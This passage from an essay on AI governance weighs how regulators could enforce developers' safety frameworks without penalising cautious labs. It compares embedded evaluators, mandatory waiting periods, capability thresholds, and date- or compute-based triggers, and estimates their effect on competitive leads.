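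These laws let companies decide most of what the frameworks contain. Suppose A's framework requires three months of safeguards at the research level and B's requires two weeks of testing. A regulator that enforces both as written cuts A's lead to a month and a half, and punishes A if it finishes early. This gives A a good reason to promise less next time. Zvi wonders whether this explains why Anthropic calls the targets in its safety roadmap goals rather than commitments. Anthropic also complies with these laws through a separate document, so a regulator enforcing that document wouldn't necessarily be enforcing the more ambitious policy.

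To restore A's lead, a law would have to set the same minimum safeguards for every developer at the same level. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants commitments such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Karnofsky, who later led the work on the Anthropic policy that dropped the promise to pause, also argued in 2024 that governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than the companies would regulate themselves.

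A national law still doesn't cover foreign companies. Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American ones. A single three-month delay for every American company would leave a gap of 3 to 9 months, but a similar delay for each new generation of models would eventually close that gap unless China had the same rule.

### Evaluators and waiting periods

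Outside evaluators working inside a company could make it harder for the company to skew its judgment of whether it has reached the milestone. METR's investigation at Anthropic showed that outsiders can examine unreleased models and internal records, although the company controlled what METR could publish. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators and that Altman had pledged to match it. But placing evaluators only at Company A would leave A worse off, because they would notice sooner that it had reached the milestone while Company B continued to judge itself. Evaluators solve the problem of honest reporting, but A still needs B to have the same duties.

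Another option is a waiting period that doesn't depend on what the model can do. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

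The progress a developer loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much the model would have sped up its research. If the model would have made research 1.7 times as fast and the company had no other useful AI, a 14-day wait loses about 10 days of progress (0.7 × 14). On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lose six to nine weeks. The real loss would be smaller, since staff could keep using the previous model. If every developer has to wait, nobody needs to decide whether a model can do a researcher's job, and competitors stay roughly the same distance apart. The remaining loophole is the exemption for safety work, because the company decides which research counts as safety.

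OpenAI also proposed common rules on 30 November. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with a combination of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and other tests. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Perplexity is much easier to measure than job performance, but somebody would still have to set the thresholds and check every company's proof.

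### Triggers by date or computing power

A date is the hardest trigger to manipulate. If a law required every developer to stop for the same three months, A would stay four months ahead of B. Under a rule based on a milestone, A's lead would shrink to one month before recovering. But the date is hard to choose. Forecasts of job milestones differ by decades, so a date set years ahead could force companies to protect models that don't need it, or could come after dangerous models already exist.

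Legislators already use computing power to decide which developers the rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Companies know roughly how much computing they will use before training begins, so they can plan the safeguards by then. But computing power is a poor measure of a model's ability, and later developers need less of it to reach the same ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, B can match A's model four months later with about 69 per cent of the computing. If the limit were just below A's total, the rule would not cover B, and A alone would again pay for the safeguards.

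A lower limit would cover both companies, but also many models that are far from able to do a researcher's job. It is therefore better suited to deciding who must be tested than who must stop. A law could require every developer that uses more than a modest amount of computing power to let outsiders test its models, and require the expensive safeguards only for those that reach the research level. B would then face the same tests as A before it caught up, and would have little reason to expect a more lenient assessment when it did.
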